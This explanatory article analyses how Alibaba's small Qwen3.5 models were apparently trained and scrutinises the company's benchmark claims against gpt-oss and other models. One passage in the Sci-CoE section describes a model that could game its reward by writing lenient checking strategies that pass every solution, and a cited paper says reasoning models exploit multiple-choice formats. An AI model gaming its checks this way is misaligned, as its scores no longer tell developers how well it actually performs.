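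Mixing images with text normally slows training because the encoder and the language layers have different workloads, so one part of the hardware waits for the other. Alibaba Cloud says that it distributed the encoder and the language layers across processors separately and reached nearly the same throughput on mixed data as on text alone. The "near-100% multimodal training efficiency" on the small models' cards refers to this relative speed, not to how much a model learns from each image. The announcement also attributes part of the gain to sparse activations, which the small dense models do not have.

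### What "natively multimodal" means

Alibaba calls Qwen3.5 natively multimodal because it was trained with early fusion. The models still output only text. The 4B, for example, can describe a photo but cannot return an edited version. At most, it can write code that draws a simple picture when another program runs it. The models also have no audio encoder, so they process a video as a series of frames without its soundtrack.

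The label also doesn't reliably identify the training method. Han and colleagues describe Qwen3.5-Omni as "natively pretrained", even though they added its audio encoder to an existing language model.

### One round of reinforcement learning

Alibaba attributes most of the improvement in post-training to reinforcement learning (RL). In pretraining, the model learns to imitate existing text. In RL, it produces its own attempts at a task, and the training program adjusts it according to how well they score.

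Suppose the task is to calculate how many minutes a train takes if it leaves at 9:40 and arrives at 13:05. The model writes eight attempts, which differ because it picks each token partly at random. A short program compares each final answer with the correct one, 205, and gives a score of 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose two attempts are right, so the average score is 0.25. In a common form of RL, the training program then changes the parameters in the direction

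Σᵢ (rᵢ − r̄) ∇ log p(yᵢ | x)

Here x is the task, yᵢ is attempt number i, rᵢ is its score and r̄ is the average score of the group. p(yᵢ | x) is the probability the model gives that attempt, and ∇ log p(yᵢ | x) is the direction in which changing the parameters raises this probability fastest. The two correct attempts get a weight of 0.75 and the six wrong ones get −0.25. The model becomes more likely to write something like the correct attempts, including the reasoning that led to the answer, and less likely to write something like the wrong ones. The program then repeats this with new tasks. Alibaba has not said which RL formula it used for the small models, but the main methods share this cycle.

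If all eight attempts are right, or all eight are wrong, every score equals the average and the sum is zero. The model therefore learns from a task only when some attempts succeed and others fail, so a developer needs harder tasks as the model improves, and tasks that suit a 9B model may be useless for a 0.8B one.

An agent can take dozens of steps in one attempt at a task. The model might get a folder with a broken program, run commands, read the error messages and edit the code. A set of tests then determines the score. The task, the software that responds to the model's actions, and the scoring rule together make up an environment.

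### What Alibaba scaled

Alibaba Cloud says the gains over Qwen3 came mainly from scaling "virtually all RL tasks and environments we could conceive". It emphasizes harder environments and skills that carry over to new tasks, and says it did not optimize for particular benchmarks. The tasks covered text, images and multi-turn conversations, and according to the model cards they became more complex as training went on.

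The cards also mention RL "across million-agent environments". This seems to refer to the training system's capacity rather than the number of training tasks, since Alibaba writes in the flagship announcement that the system can "accommodate million-scale agent scaffolds and environments". A scaffold is the software that gives a model its tools and passes back the results. Alibaba has not said how many distinct environments it used for any model.

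As evidence, Alibaba Cloud presents a chart in which agent performance, measured by the model's average rank on five agent benchmarks, rises as the RL environments scale up. Rank depends on which other models are compared, and a small difference in score can move a model up several places, so it is hard to tell from the chart how much the model improved.

Outside experiments on the small models suggest that the quality of environments matters as much as their number. *Learning Generalizable Behaviors for Terminal Agents* (2026) describes RL on the 2B, 4B and 9B, plus a later 27B model, using tasks that an agent solves by typing commands. The researchers filtered out about 70 percent of an existing collection of environments. The gains from training on the rest were larger than those the original project got from the full collection, by an average of 106 percent on one benchmark and 30 percent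 on another. The training setups differed slightly, but the result is a good reason not to treat a million environments as an achievement in itself. The experiments also show that RL can directly improve models as small as 2B.

### The asynchronous training system

Long attempts waste processor time in a simple RL system, where all the processors generate attempts and wait for the slowest one to finish before updating the model. If most attempts take one minute and a few take twenty, much of the hardware is idle most of the time.

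Alibaba Cloud describes a system in which one group of processors generates attempts continuously while another uses the finished attempts to update the model and sends the new parameters back. Neither group has to wait for the other, but the separation causes two problems. An attempt that started before the latest update comes from an older version of the model, so its score may be a poor guide to improving the current one. Short attempts also finish first, so the training data can fill up with easy tasks. Alibaba says its system limits both effects, but does not explain how or publish measurements.

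Several other techniques save time or keep the two groups consistent. The system does its calculations with 8-bit numbers and generates attempts faster with speculative decoding, the draft-and-check method that multi-token prediction also uses. Router replay, which is useful only for mixture-of-experts models, makes the software that learns from an attempt use the same experts for each token as the software that generated it. Without replay, the two can pick different experts. Alibaba reports that all these measures together made training three to five times as fast, but it doesn't give the baseline.

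### What Alibaba has said about the small models

Most of these details come from an announcement that Alibaba published two weeks before it released the small models. The table compares that announcement with the highlights on the small models' cards.

| Statement | In the flagship announcement | On the small models' cards |
|---|---|---|
| Early fusion of text and images | Yes | Yes |
| 201 languages and dialects | Yes | Yes |
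| RL at the scale of a million environments or agents | As a capacity of the system | As a highlight of the family |
| Asynchronous RL | Yes, for "all sizes" | Yes, without details |
| Stricter filtering, more science and reasoning data | Yes | No |
| 8-bit training and a three- to fivefold speedup in RL | Yes | No |
| Training on the outputs of larger models | No | No |

Even a "yes" in the last column is fairly weak evidence. The highlights wrongly attribute a mixture-of-experts design to the small models, so Alibaba evidently did not adapt them to each size. Early fusion is still very likely, since all four models have a vision encoder and accept images. The claims about RL are harder to check. Product Hunt's *0.8B-9B native multimodal w/ more intelligence, less compute*, a listing on a site for new products, credits the small series specifically with "scaled RL" but gives no details.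 A system that supports models of all sizes could have trained the 0.8B on the same tasks as the flagship, on easier ones, or hardly at all.

### Whether the small models learned from larger ones

A small model can also improve by distillation, which means learning from the outputs of a larger "teacher" model. In the simplest form, the teacher writes answers and the small model learns to predict them token by token. In on-policy distillation, the small model writes its own answer, then adjusts its probabilities for each next token to be closer to the ones the teacher would have given. This provides a correction at every token, whereas RL usually provides one score for a whole attempt.

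Qwen used both forms for the previous generation, Qwen3. The largest Qwen3 models went through four stages of post-training, which Alibaba Cloud listed as training on examples of long reasoning, RL on reasoning tasks, combining the thinking and direct modes, and general RL. The smaller models, from 0.6B to 14B, mostly skipped this process. According to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025), they learned from larger Qwen3 models instead, which gave better results than RL for about a tenth of the computing time.

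There is no such statement for Qwen3.5. logdew's blog post *The Qwen3.5 Small Series Shock* claims that Alibaba distilled the small models from the 397B and medium-sized models, and that the Qwen team thought this worked better than RL. But its description closely matches the method in the Qwen3 report, down to the term "strong-to-weak distillation", so the author may have assumed that Qwen3.5 used the same method.

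That assumption is reasonable, because distillation worked well and took little compute for Qwen3, and the team was still using it in 2026. Han and colleagues trained separate specialist models for areas such as coding and vision, all starting from a Qwen3.5 base model, and then trained Qwen3.5-Omni on data the specialists had generated. Alibaba very likely used its larger models to help train the 0.8B, but this is an inference from how it trained other models, and nothing it has published about the small models confirms it.

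Distillation from one small model to another does work. *WinDOM* (2026) reports training the 2B to find the right place to click in a screenshot. Ordinary fine-tuning raised its accuracy on tasks like the training data from 70.0 to 82.1 percent, but its average on three other tests barely changed, from 60.9 to 60.8. With the 4B as teacher, the 2B reached only 76.5 percent on tasks like the training data, but 65.0 on the others. The 2B seems to have learned something more general from the 4B, at least for this skill.

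### The Sci-CoE experiments

One outside project, *Sci-CoE* (He, Feng and colleagues, 2026), has applied the same RL method to all four sizes. It tried to train models on science questions without needing a correct answer for each one. A single model writes several solutions to a question and several strategies for checking them, such as working backwards from the answer or testing whether the units match. A larger model, Qwen3-235B-A22B, applies every strategy to every solution and records a pass or a fail.

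The training has two stages. The first uses 4,000 questions with known answers. A solution scores 1 if its answer is correct, and a strategy scores well if it passes all the correct solutions and rejects most of the wrong ones. The second stage uses 18,000 questions without answers, and a solution's score is the share of strategies that it passes. The model could learn to write strategies so lenient that every solution passes. All solutions would then score the same and, as in the train example, the model would learn nothing. He and colleagues therefore gave extra credit for strategies that differ from one another, but discouraged ones that stray too far from the rest.

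They started from the released, post-trained models, which they call "base models". The table shows the percentage of correct answers before this training and after its second stage. GPQA Diamond is a set of 198 difficult multiple-choice science questions, and UGPhysics contains undergraduate physics problems.

| Model | GPQA Diamond | MMLU-Pro | UGPhysics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 81.31 → 79.29 | 81.06 → 81.34 | 45.07 → 45.96 |
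| Qwen3.5-4B | 71.21 → 73.74 | 78.25 → 78.38 | 43.57 → 43.61 |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 52.02 → 55.05 | 62.92 → 63.40 | 18.91 → 19.35 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | 35.35 → 36.36 | 40.91 → 40.72 | 7.59 → 7.90 |

The 2B's gain of 3.03 points on GPQA Diamond is the largest in the table and amounts to six more correct answers out of 198. At a score near 50 percent, the standard error of a single result is about 3.5 points, so this gain could easily be chance, as could the 9B's loss of four answers. The most convincing improvement came when the researchers gave the 4B 30,000 questions without answers instead of 18,000. Its MMLU-Pro score rose from 78.25 to 79.80, and chance is a less likely explanation because that benchmark has about 12,000 questions.

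The test conditions also affect the two smallest models' results. He and colleagues stopped every response at 32,768 tokens, although Qwen recommends allowing 81,920. The 0.8B and 2B often got stuck in repetitive reasoning and never reached an answer. If the training taught the 2B to finish sooner, its score could rise even if it learned no more science.

The small gains may be due to the choice of questions. The researchers had selected the 30,000 questions to suit the older Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B, and they suspect that many were too easy for the 9B and some too hard for the 0.8B. The older models' results count against the explanation that Alibaba's own RL had left little to improve, since those models gained 1.12 and 1.15 points on MMLU-Pro with the same questions, less than the 4B did.

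Sci-CoE cannot show how Alibaba trained the models, because it started from models Alibaba had already finished training and used its own questions, scoring and judge. To investigate Alibaba's method, researchers could train one copy of the published 2B base model with RL and another with a larger Qwen3.5 model as teacher, then compare both with the finished 2B model that Alibaba released. A close match with one copy would still not prove which method Alibaba used, but it would be better evidence than the company's past practice.

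## Alibaba's own benchmark tables

Alibaba has published much more about the small models' scores than about their training. The 9B and 4B model cards share one set of results, from 26 language tests and 44 vision tests, and the 2B and 0.8B cards share another. Alibaba ran the tests itself, as The Batch pointed out in *Qwen3.5 Outperforms Bigger Models, Leads Vision Benchmarks*.

Most of the attention went to the comparison between the 9B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. VentureBeat reported that the 9B "outperforms the 13.5x larger" model on key benchmarks. In Alibaba's tables, the 9B scores higher on some kinds of task and lower on others, and the size ratio depends on which parameters one counts.

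### What "13 times smaller" compares

OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B and the smaller gpt-oss-20B in August 2025, seven months before the small Qwen3.5 models. Both are open-weight mixture-of-experts models that handle only text. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), each of the larger model's 36 layers has 128 experts and uses four of them for each token, so only 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active at a time.

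| | Qwen3.5-9B | gpt-oss-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | about 9 billion | 116.8 billion |
| Parameters used per token of text | about 8 billion | 5.1 billion |
| Size of the published weights | 19.3 GB | 65.3 GB |

VentureBeat quoted the AI educator Paul Couvert calling the 9B "13x smaller", which is right for total parameters. But the 9B uses about 1.6 times as many parameters for each token, so each token takes more arithmetic.

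OpenAI's files are only 3.4 times as large as Alibaba's, because OpenAI stores the experts' parameters at 4.25 bits each and Alibaba uses about 16 bits. OpenAI did its post-training with the parameters already in the smaller format, so its scores reflect any resulting loss of accuracy. Users can also store the 9B's parameters in fewer bits, but Alibaba's scores presumably apply to the 16-bit version.

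For someone choosing a model for a laptop, the total parameter count matters most. OpenAI designed gpt-oss-120B to fit on a single graphics processor with 80 GB of memory, which is far more than most laptops have.

### Results on 22 language tests

Alibaba gives scores for both the 9B and gpt-oss-120B on 22 language tests. The table below shows these alongside scores for the 4B and gpt-oss-20B, all from Qwen's model card for the 9B. Higher is better on every test.

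| Test | What it asks for | gpt-oss-120B | 9B | gpt-oss-20B | 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | Academic questions with ten options | 80.8 | 82.5 | 74.8 | 79.1 |
| MMLU-Redux | Corrected questions from MMLU | 91.0 | 91.1 | 87.8 | 88.8 |
| C-Eval | Exam questions in Chinese | 76.2 | 88.2 | 71.4 | 85.1 |
| SuperGPQA | Graduate-level questions from many fields | 54.6 | 58.2 | 48.5 | 52.9 |
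| GPQA Diamond | Hard science questions with four options | 80.1 | 81.7 | 71.5 | 76.2 |
| IFEval | Obeying instructions such as a word limit | 88.9 | 91.5 | 88.2 | 89.8 |
| IFBench | Obeying less familiar instructions | 69.0 | 64.5 | 65.1 | 59.2 |
| MultiChallenge | Staying consistent over a long conversation | 45.3 | 54.5 | 40.1 | 49.0 |
| AA-LCR | Reasoning across several long documents | 50.7 | 63.0 | 30.7 | 57.0 |
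| LongBench v2 | Multiple-choice questions on long texts | 48.2 | 55.2 | 45.6 | 50.0 |
| HMMT Feb 25 | Contest mathematics, February 2025 | 90.0 | 83.2 | 76.7 | 74.0 |
| HMMT Nov 25 | Contest mathematics, November 2025 | 90.0 | 82.9 | 81.8 | 76.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | Contest programming | 82.7 | 65.6 | 74.6 | 55.8 |
| OJBench | Harder contest programming | 41.5 | 29.2 | 36.3 | 24.1 |
| MMMLU | MMLU translated into 14 languages | 78.2 | 81.2 | 69.7 | 76.1 |
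| MMLU-ProX | MMLU-Pro in 29 languages | 74.5 | 76.3 | 67.3 | 71.5 |
| NOVA-63 | Subject questions in many languages | 51.1 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 54.3 |
| INCLUDE | Local exam questions in many languages | 74.0 | 75.6 | 65.3 | 71.0 |
| Global PIQA | Everyday physical common sense | 84.1 | 83.2 | 79.8 | 78.9 |
| PolyMATH | Mathematics in many languages | 54.0 | 57.3 | 30.9 | 51.1 |
| WMT24++ | Translation | 74.4 | 72.6 | 67.8 | 66.6 |
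| MAXIFE | Obeying instructions in many languages | 83.7 | 83.4 | 80.1 | 78.0 |

The 9B leads gpt-oss-120B on 14 of these tests and trails on 8. Excluding the eight tests with gaps smaller than two points, it leads on 9 and trails on 5. Over all 22 tests, the 9B averages 71.7 and gpt-oss-120B averages 71.0. The leads nearly cancel out, though an average of such different tests doesn't measure anything definite.

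The 9B model scores higher than gpt-oss-120B on all five tests of academic knowledge and both long-document tests, but lower on both mathematics contests and both programming tests.

### Knowledge and long documents

Supporters of the headline cite GPQA Diamond more than any other test. According to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026), experts in biology, physics and chemistry wrote the 448 questions of the full GPQA set to be hard to answer with a web search. Specialists in a question's field got 65 percent right, while skilled people from other fields got 34 percent, even with free use of the web and an average of more than 30 minutes per question. The Diamond subset is the 198 questions that both expert reviewers answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong.

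The 9B's lead on knowledge tests is surprising, because a model with more parameters has room for more facts. OpenAI attributes gpt-oss-20B's lower GPQA score to its size. The training data may partly explain the 9B's lead. *Introducing gpt-oss* describes OpenAI's data as mostly English, which would put gpt-oss-120B at a disadvantage on C-Eval, where the 9B leads by 12 points.

Size seems to matter among Alibaba's own models. The card also lists Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking, an earlier model with 80 billion total parameters and 3 billion active. It beats the 9B on four of the five knowledge tests, scoring 60.8 against 58.2 on SuperGPQA, for example. The 9B scores higher on GPQA Diamond, with 81.7 against 77.2.

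The 9B's most encouraging results are on long documents. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed AA-LCR to resemble the work of drawing conclusions from a stack of reports. Each of its 100 questions comes with a set of real documents averaging about 100,000 tokens, and the model has to combine several passages to find the answer. The 9B scores 63.0, compared with 50.7 for gpt-oss-120B.

The context window may account for some of the 9B's lead over gpt-oss-120B on AA-LCR. gpt-oss-120B has a 131,072-token window, so a typical question leaves about 31,000 tokens for its reasoning and answer, compared with about 162,000 for the 9B. But Qwen3-Next has the same window as the 9B and a similar mix of DeltaNet and attention layers, yet scores only 51.7. Better training is therefore a more likely cause of most of the improvement.

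The 9B also outscores gpt-oss-120B on LongBench v2, 55.2 to 48.2. Human experts with 15 minutes per question got 53.7 percent right, according to the benchmark's project page, *LongBench v2*.

### Contest mathematics and code

HMMT is the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, a contest for strong school students. Its problems have definite answers, such as a number or a formula, and aren't multiple choice, so guessing hardly helps. gpt-oss-120B scores 90.0 on both the February and the November 2025 contests, about 7 points more than the 9B model.

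In LiveCodeBench, a model writes programs to solve coding contest problems, and a solution counts only if its output is correct on every test input. gpt-oss-120B scores 82.7 and the 9B scores 65.6, the largest gap between them in the table. Even gpt-oss-20B, with 3.6 billion active parameters, beats the 9B by 9 points. Based on these tables, a programmer choosing between the models has little reason to prefer the 9B, apart from memory use.

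PolyMATH is an exception, a mathematics test on which the 9B leads gpt-oss-120B by 3.3 points. Its problems come in many languages, which may offset the larger model's advantage in mathematics.

### How certain the gaps are

The 9B's lead on GPQA Diamond is 1.6 points, or about three questions out of 198. Suppose the 198 questions are a random sample from a very large pool of similar ones, and a model can answer a share p of that pool. The standard error, the typical distance between its score on a sample of n questions and p, is

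√(p(1 − p) / n) = √(0.81 × 0.19 / 198) ≈ 0.028

or 2.8 points. The gap between two models combines the errors of both. If the errors are independent, the standard error of the gap is about 3.9 points, more than twice the gap itself.

The two models' errors aren't independent, since both answered the same questions and probably found many of the same ones hard, but accounting for this still doesn't support the claim. In the most favorable case, the 9B answered every question that gpt-oss-120B did, plus three more. If two equally good models disagreed on only three questions, one of them would get all three right a quarter of the time, which is also the chance that three coin tosses all land the same way.

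Neither 81.7 nor 80.1 percent of 198 is a whole number of questions, so each score is probably an average over several runs. Averaging reduces the randomness in a model's answers but not the luck in which questions the test includes. The testing company Vals AI gives a margin of 2.25 points for its own GPQA result in *GPT OSS 120B*. That is similar in size to the 1.6-point gap between the two scores here, so the models are effectively tied on this test.

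The same calculation gives different results for other tests. The MMLU-Pro question count is approximate, and the HMMT row combines both contests, assuming the usual 30 problems each.

| Test | Questions | Leader | Gap | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | 12,000 | 9B | 1.7 | 0.5 |
| GPQA Diamond | 198 | 9B | 1.6 | 3.9 |
| LongBench v2 | 503 | 9B | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| AA-LCR | 100 | 9B | 12.3 | 7.0 |
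| HMMT, both contests | 60 | gpt-oss-120B | 7.0 | 6.2 |

As a rule of thumb, a gap of more than two standard errors is unlikely to be chance. The 9B's small lead on MMLU-Pro easily exceeds that threshold, but gpt-oss-120B's larger lead in contest mathematics does not. The gap on AA-LCR is just under two standard errors, though the LongBench v2 result supports it. The 17.1-point gap in programming is unlikely to be chance, since it would be 2.8 standard errors even if LiveCodeBench had only 100 problems.

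These figures account only for chance variation in which questions the test includes. A different prompt or setting can easily move a score by more than 1.7 points, so the MMLU-Pro result may be statistically reliable and still not reflect greater knowledge in the 9B.

### Two misleading figures for gpt-oss-120B

Several websites overstate the 9B's GPQA lead over gpt-oss-120B. *Qwen3.5 9B outperforms 120B*, an unsigned post, lists 81.7 for the 9B and 71.5 for gpt-oss-120B, and a nearly identical post of March 6 repeats the claim. The 71.5 is gpt-oss-20B's score, and the mistake inflates the 9B's lead from 1.6 points to 10.2. OpenAI reports 80.1 for the 120B and 71.5 for the 20B, both without tools and at the highest reasoning level, and Alibaba's table has the same values in neighboring columns.

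The other figure, in Alibaba's table, is gpt-oss-120B's score on MMMLU, the multilingual version of MMLU. VentureBeat cited this benchmark and GPQA Diamond to support its headline. Alibaba lists 81.2 for the 9B and 78.2 for gpt-oss-120B, but OpenAI reports 81.3 for gpt-oss-120B at its highest reasoning level. With OpenAI's figure, the 9B trails by 0.1 points, and the overall count becomes 13 to 9.

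Different reasoning levels or grading could explain the discrepancy without either company having made a mistake. The gpt-oss models have three reasoning levels, and OpenAI's MMMLU score at the middle level is 79.3, close to Alibaba's figure. The grading may also differ. OpenAI strips formatting from each response and looks for translations of the word "Answer", so a stricter grader could reject correct answers that OpenAI accepts. Either way, neither of the two results behind the headline shows a clear win.

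### Vision

The gpt-oss models cannot process images, so for the vision tests Alibaba compared its models with Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and the August 2025 version of GPT-5 Nano, the smallest model in OpenAI's GPT-5 series. Neither Google nor OpenAI has published its model's size. The table shows selected results from Qwen's card for the 4B, which also includes the older Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B.

| Test | What it asks for | GPT-5 Nano | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B | 9B | 4B |
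|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | College questions with images | 75.8 | 73.4 | 76.0 | 78.4 | 77.6 |
| MMMU-Pro | A harder version of MMMU | 57.2 | 59.7 | 63.0 | 70.1 | 66.3 |
| MathVision | Contest mathematics with diagrams | 62.2 | 52.1 | 65.7 | 78.9 | 74.6 |
| VlmsAreBlind | Judging simple shapes and lines | 66.7 | 68.4 | 72.5 | 93.7 | 92.6 |
| SimpleVQA | Short factual questions about images | 46.0 | 54.1 | 54.3 | 51.2 | 43.4 |
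| OmniDocBench 1.5 | Converting pages into structured text | 55.9 | 79.4 | 86.8 | 87.7 | 86.2 |
| CharXiv | Reasoning about charts in papers | 50.1 | 56.1 | 56.6 | 73.0 | 70.8 |
| CountBench | Counting objects | 80.0 | 79.2 | 90.0 | 97.2 | 96.3 |
| LingoQA | Questions about driving videos | 57.0 | 17.8 | 62.0 | 80.4 | 74.4 |
| VideoMME | Questions about videos with subtitles | 71.7 | 74.6 | 79.9 | 84.5 | 83.5 |
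| OSWorld-Verified | Completing tasks on a desktop computer | – | – | 30.6 | 41.8 | 35.6 |
| MedXpertQA-MM | Medical exam questions with images | 26.7 | 35.3 | 35.5 | 49.9 | 42.9 |

These results are much more one-sided than the language results. The 9B beats GPT-5 Nano on all 36 tests with scores for both models, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on 36 of 37. Many of the leads are large. The 9B leads GPT-5 Nano by 12.9 points on MMMU-Pro and 31.8 on OmniDocBench, and leads Flash-Lite by 10.4 and 8.3 points on the same tests.

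SimpleVQA is the only test on which Flash-Lite wins, and the only one on which the older Qwen3-VL-30B-A3B beats the 9B. Its questions are about facts related to what an image shows, such as the name of a building, and have no answer options. A model can interpret the image correctly and still fail to name the building. The result fits the idea that small models can store fewer facts. Multiple-choice tests may hide this limit because a model can often rule out wrong options. *Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (2025) raises the broader concern that reasoning models exploit the multiple-choice format.

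Some of the rivals' scores are low enough to suggest a problem with the test setup. Flash-Lite gets 17.8 on LingoQA and 32.1 on We-Math, a visual mathematics test, while GPT-5 Nano gets 57.0 and 62.5 respectively. Flash-Lite may be that weak at these tasks, but an awkward prompt or a parser that misses its answers could also explain the scores. Google also turns off the model's thinking by default, and the card doesn't say whether Alibaba turned it on.

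On MathVision, Alibaba gave the rivals an advantage. It used one fixed prompt for its own models, but tried two for the others and reported the better score. For three other tests, the card lists Qwen3.5 scores with and without "CI", presumably a code interpreter that lets the model run programs, for example to enlarge part of an image. On one of these, TIR-Bench, the 9B scores 45.6 with CI and 31.9 without. GPT-5 Nano and Flash-Lite have one score each, 18.5 and 21.5, so the 9B leads them in either setting.

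Of the six document understanding tests, the 9B scores above 90 only on AI2D (90.2), which uses diagrams from school science books. VentureBeat overstated the results when it wrote that the small models have "scores exceeding 90% on document understanding benchmarks".

GPT-5 Nano is missing from the language table, so Alibaba's results don't show whether the 9B beats it on text. The language table for the medium-sized 27B does include OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, the next size up from Nano. The gpt-oss-120B scores on the 9B and 27B cards match, which suggests Alibaba used the same setup for both.

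Among ten of the tests that appear on both cards, the 9B beats GPT-5 mini only on C-Eval. It is close on GPQA Diamond, with 81.7 against 82.8, and far behind on IFBench, with 64.5 against 75.4. The 27B scores 85.5 and 76.5 on these two tests.

### The 4B

The 4B leads gpt-oss-20B on 14 language tests and trails it on 8, including LiveCodeBench, where it is 18.8 points behind. The 9B leads and trails gpt-oss-120B on the same tests. Chance is unlikely to produce the same split twice, so Alibaba and OpenAI evidently trained their models to have different strengths.

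The 4B beats gpt-oss-120B on only 6 of 22 tests, including both long-document tests. VentureBeat also quotes Couvert as calling the 4B "almost as capable" as the earlier 80B-A3B model, Qwen3-Next. The table supports this on some tests. The 4B is one point behind Qwen3-Next on GPQA Diamond and slightly ahead on the February HMMT contest (74.0 against 73.7). But it trails by 12.9 points on LiveCodeBench and scores lower on 17 of the 26 language tests overall.

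Four of those 26 tests measure how well a model works as an agent, and Alibaba gives no gpt-oss scores for them. BFCL-V4 tests whether a model calls software functions correctly. In TAU2-Bench, the model uses a company's tools and follows the company's rules to serve a simulated customer. VITA-Bench and DeepPlanning involve longer tasks, such as arranging services or planning a trip.

| Test | 4B | 9B | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B |
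|---|---|---|---|---|
| BFCL-V4 | 50.3 | 66.1 | 42.4 | 49.7 |
| TAU2-Bench | 79.9 | 79.1 | 41.9 | 57.4 |
| VITA-Bench | 22.0 | 29.8 | 14.1 | 29.5 |
| DeepPlanning | 17.6 | 18.0 | 4.9 | 0.4 |

The 4B does best here for its size. It beats the 80B model on three of the four tests and matches the 9B on TAU2-Bench. Alibaba's reinforcement learning on agent tasks may explain these results, but the scores alone are not enough to establish this. Both small models still struggle with the longer tasks, failing DeepPlanning more than four times out of five.

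On vision tests, the 4B scores within two points of the 9B on MMMU, VlmsAreBlind, CountBench and VideoMME. It beats GPT-5 Nano on every vision test with scores for both models except SimpleVQA. The 4B trails the 9B by more on SimpleVQA (7.8 points) and MedXpertQA-MM (7.0 points), which both require a lot of specific knowledge.

### The 2B and 0.8B against older Qwen models

On Hugging Face, Alibaba compares the two smallest models with Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B-2507, both from its previous generation, and not with any other company's models. A selection of the language results follows.

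| Test | Thinking | Qwen3-1.7B | 2B | 0.8B | Qwen3-4B-2507 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro | off | 40.2 | 55.3 | 29.7 | 69.6 |
| MMMLU | off | 46.7 | 56.9 | 34.1 | 64.9 |
| IFEval | off | 68.2 | 61.2 | 52.1 | 83.4 |
| MMLU-Pro | on | 56.5 | 66.5 | 42.3 | 74.0 |
| IFBench | on | 26.7 | 41.3 | 21.0 | 50.4 |
| AA-LCR | on | 6.7 | 25.6 | 4.7 | 32.0 |
| LongBench v2 | on | 26.5 | 38.7 | 26.1 | 42.8 |
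| HMMT Feb 25 | on | 10.2 | 22.9 | – | 57.5 |
| BFCL-V4 | on | – | 43.6 | 25.3 | 39.9 |
| TAU2-Bench | on | – | 48.8 | 11.6 | 43.2 |
| PolyMATH | on | 25.2 | 26.1 | 8.2 | 46.2 |
| WMT24++ | on | 39.3 | 45.8 | 27.2 | 58.9 |

The 2B improves on Qwen3-1.7B in 25 of 26 comparisons. Some of the gain may come from size, since the 2B's files hold about 2.3 billion parameters, including its image encoder. But the difference in size can hardly explain the rise from 6.7 to 25.6 on AA-LCR. The 2B also beats the older 4B model on both agent tests but trails it on everything else, often by a wide margin.

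The 2B scores lower than Qwen3-1.7B only on IFEval with thinking off, at 61.2 compared with 68.2. This matters because the 2B does not think by default. With thinking on, it scores 78.6 on the same test, compared with 72.5 for Qwen3-1.7B. A developer who wants short, correctly formatted replies from the 2B should test both modes.

Alibaba offers no fair comparison for the 0.8B because its model card omits scores for the nearest older model, Qwen3-0.6B, which a user on Hugging Face asked for. The 0.8B scores lower than Qwen3-1.7B, which is twice its size, on every language test except NOVA-63. With thinking on, it scores below chance on GPQA. These results fit Alibaba's advice to use the model for prototypes and fine-tuning.

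Both models do better with images. With thinking on, the 2B scores 58.8 on CharXiv and 75.8 on VlmsAreBlind, compared with 37.1 and 50.0 for Qwen3-VL-2B. It also beats the larger Qwen3-VL-4B on both tests. With thinking off, the 0.8B scores 70.6 on OmniDocBench, compared with 65.9 for Qwen3-VL-2B, so reading documents may be a sensible use for it.

Qwen3-VL-2B again scores higher on SimpleVQA, with 43.6 against 38.5 for Qwen3.5-2B with thinking and 39.5 without. The 0.8B scores lower still. Without thinking, Qwen3.5-2B also does worse than the older model in spatial reasoning. It scores 33.0 to the older model's 41.8 on ERQA, a test of reasoning for robots, and 66.4 to 75.9 on EmbSpatialBench, a test of where objects are relative to one another. The card lists only one score per test for the older model, with no indication of whether thinking was on, so part of this gap may be due to different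 settings.

### What Alibaba's tests leave open

The reasoning setting can affect a score more than the choice of model. On GPQA Diamond, OpenAI reports 67.1, 73.1 and 80.1 for gpt-oss-120B at low, medium and high reasoning levels, a 13-point range that is eight times the 9B's lead. Alibaba's card doesn't name the level it used, but its GPQA figure matches OpenAI's for the high level, so the comparison on that test is fair to gpt-oss-120B. The MMMLU discrepancy leaves doubt about whether the comparisons in other rows are fair.

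Alibaba also appears to have taken its rivals' scores from more than one source. Design for Online's *OpenAI*, which reproduces Artificial Analysis results, lists gpt-oss-120B at 80.8 on MMLU-Pro, 69 on IFBench and 50.7 on AA-LCR, the same as in Alibaba's table. If Alibaba copied these numbers, then different teams tested its model and gpt-oss-120B, perhaps with different prompts and graders. For GPQA, the page lists 78.2, but Alibaba used the higher of two published scores.

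A developer's choice of prompt can favor its own model without any intent to mislead. On the 0.8B model's Hugging Face card, Alibaba recommends that benchmark prompts ask for mathematical answers in a box and multiple-choice answers in a fixed format. Alibaba knows which instructions suit Qwen3.5 but may not know the best ones for gpt-oss, which has its own conversation format. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss performs worse when other software handles this format incorrectly.

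The blank cells prevent a comparison of the 9B with gpt-oss-120B on TAU2-Bench, which many developers would want. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120B to use tools and published a score of 67.8 on the retail part of Tau-Bench, the predecessor of TAU2-Bench. Design for Online lists a score of 65.8 for it on TAU2-Bench (also written τ²-Bench). The 9B's 79.1 is higher, but the scores are not directly comparable. Artificial Analysis uses only the telecom part of TAU2-Bench in its index, according to The Batch's *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*, while Alibaba's version includes at least the airline part.

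The only open-weight models from another company in Alibaba's table are OpenAI's gpt-oss models, which were seven months old when the 9B came out. The table therefore cannot show whether the 9B was the best model of its size.

Whether the models were trained on test questions is hardest to settle, because Alibaba has not released the training data. Artificial Analysis has published the AA-LCR questions online, and the HMMT problems are also public.

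The HMMT dates allow a partial check for leaked problems. OpenAI released gpt-oss-120B three months before the November 2025 contest, so the model cannot have been trained on those problems. It scores 90.0 on both the November and February contests. Alibaba released the 9B after both contests, so any leak of the November problems could only have helped the 9B, which still trails gpt-oss-120B by 7.1 points on that contest.

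## Tests by outside evaluators

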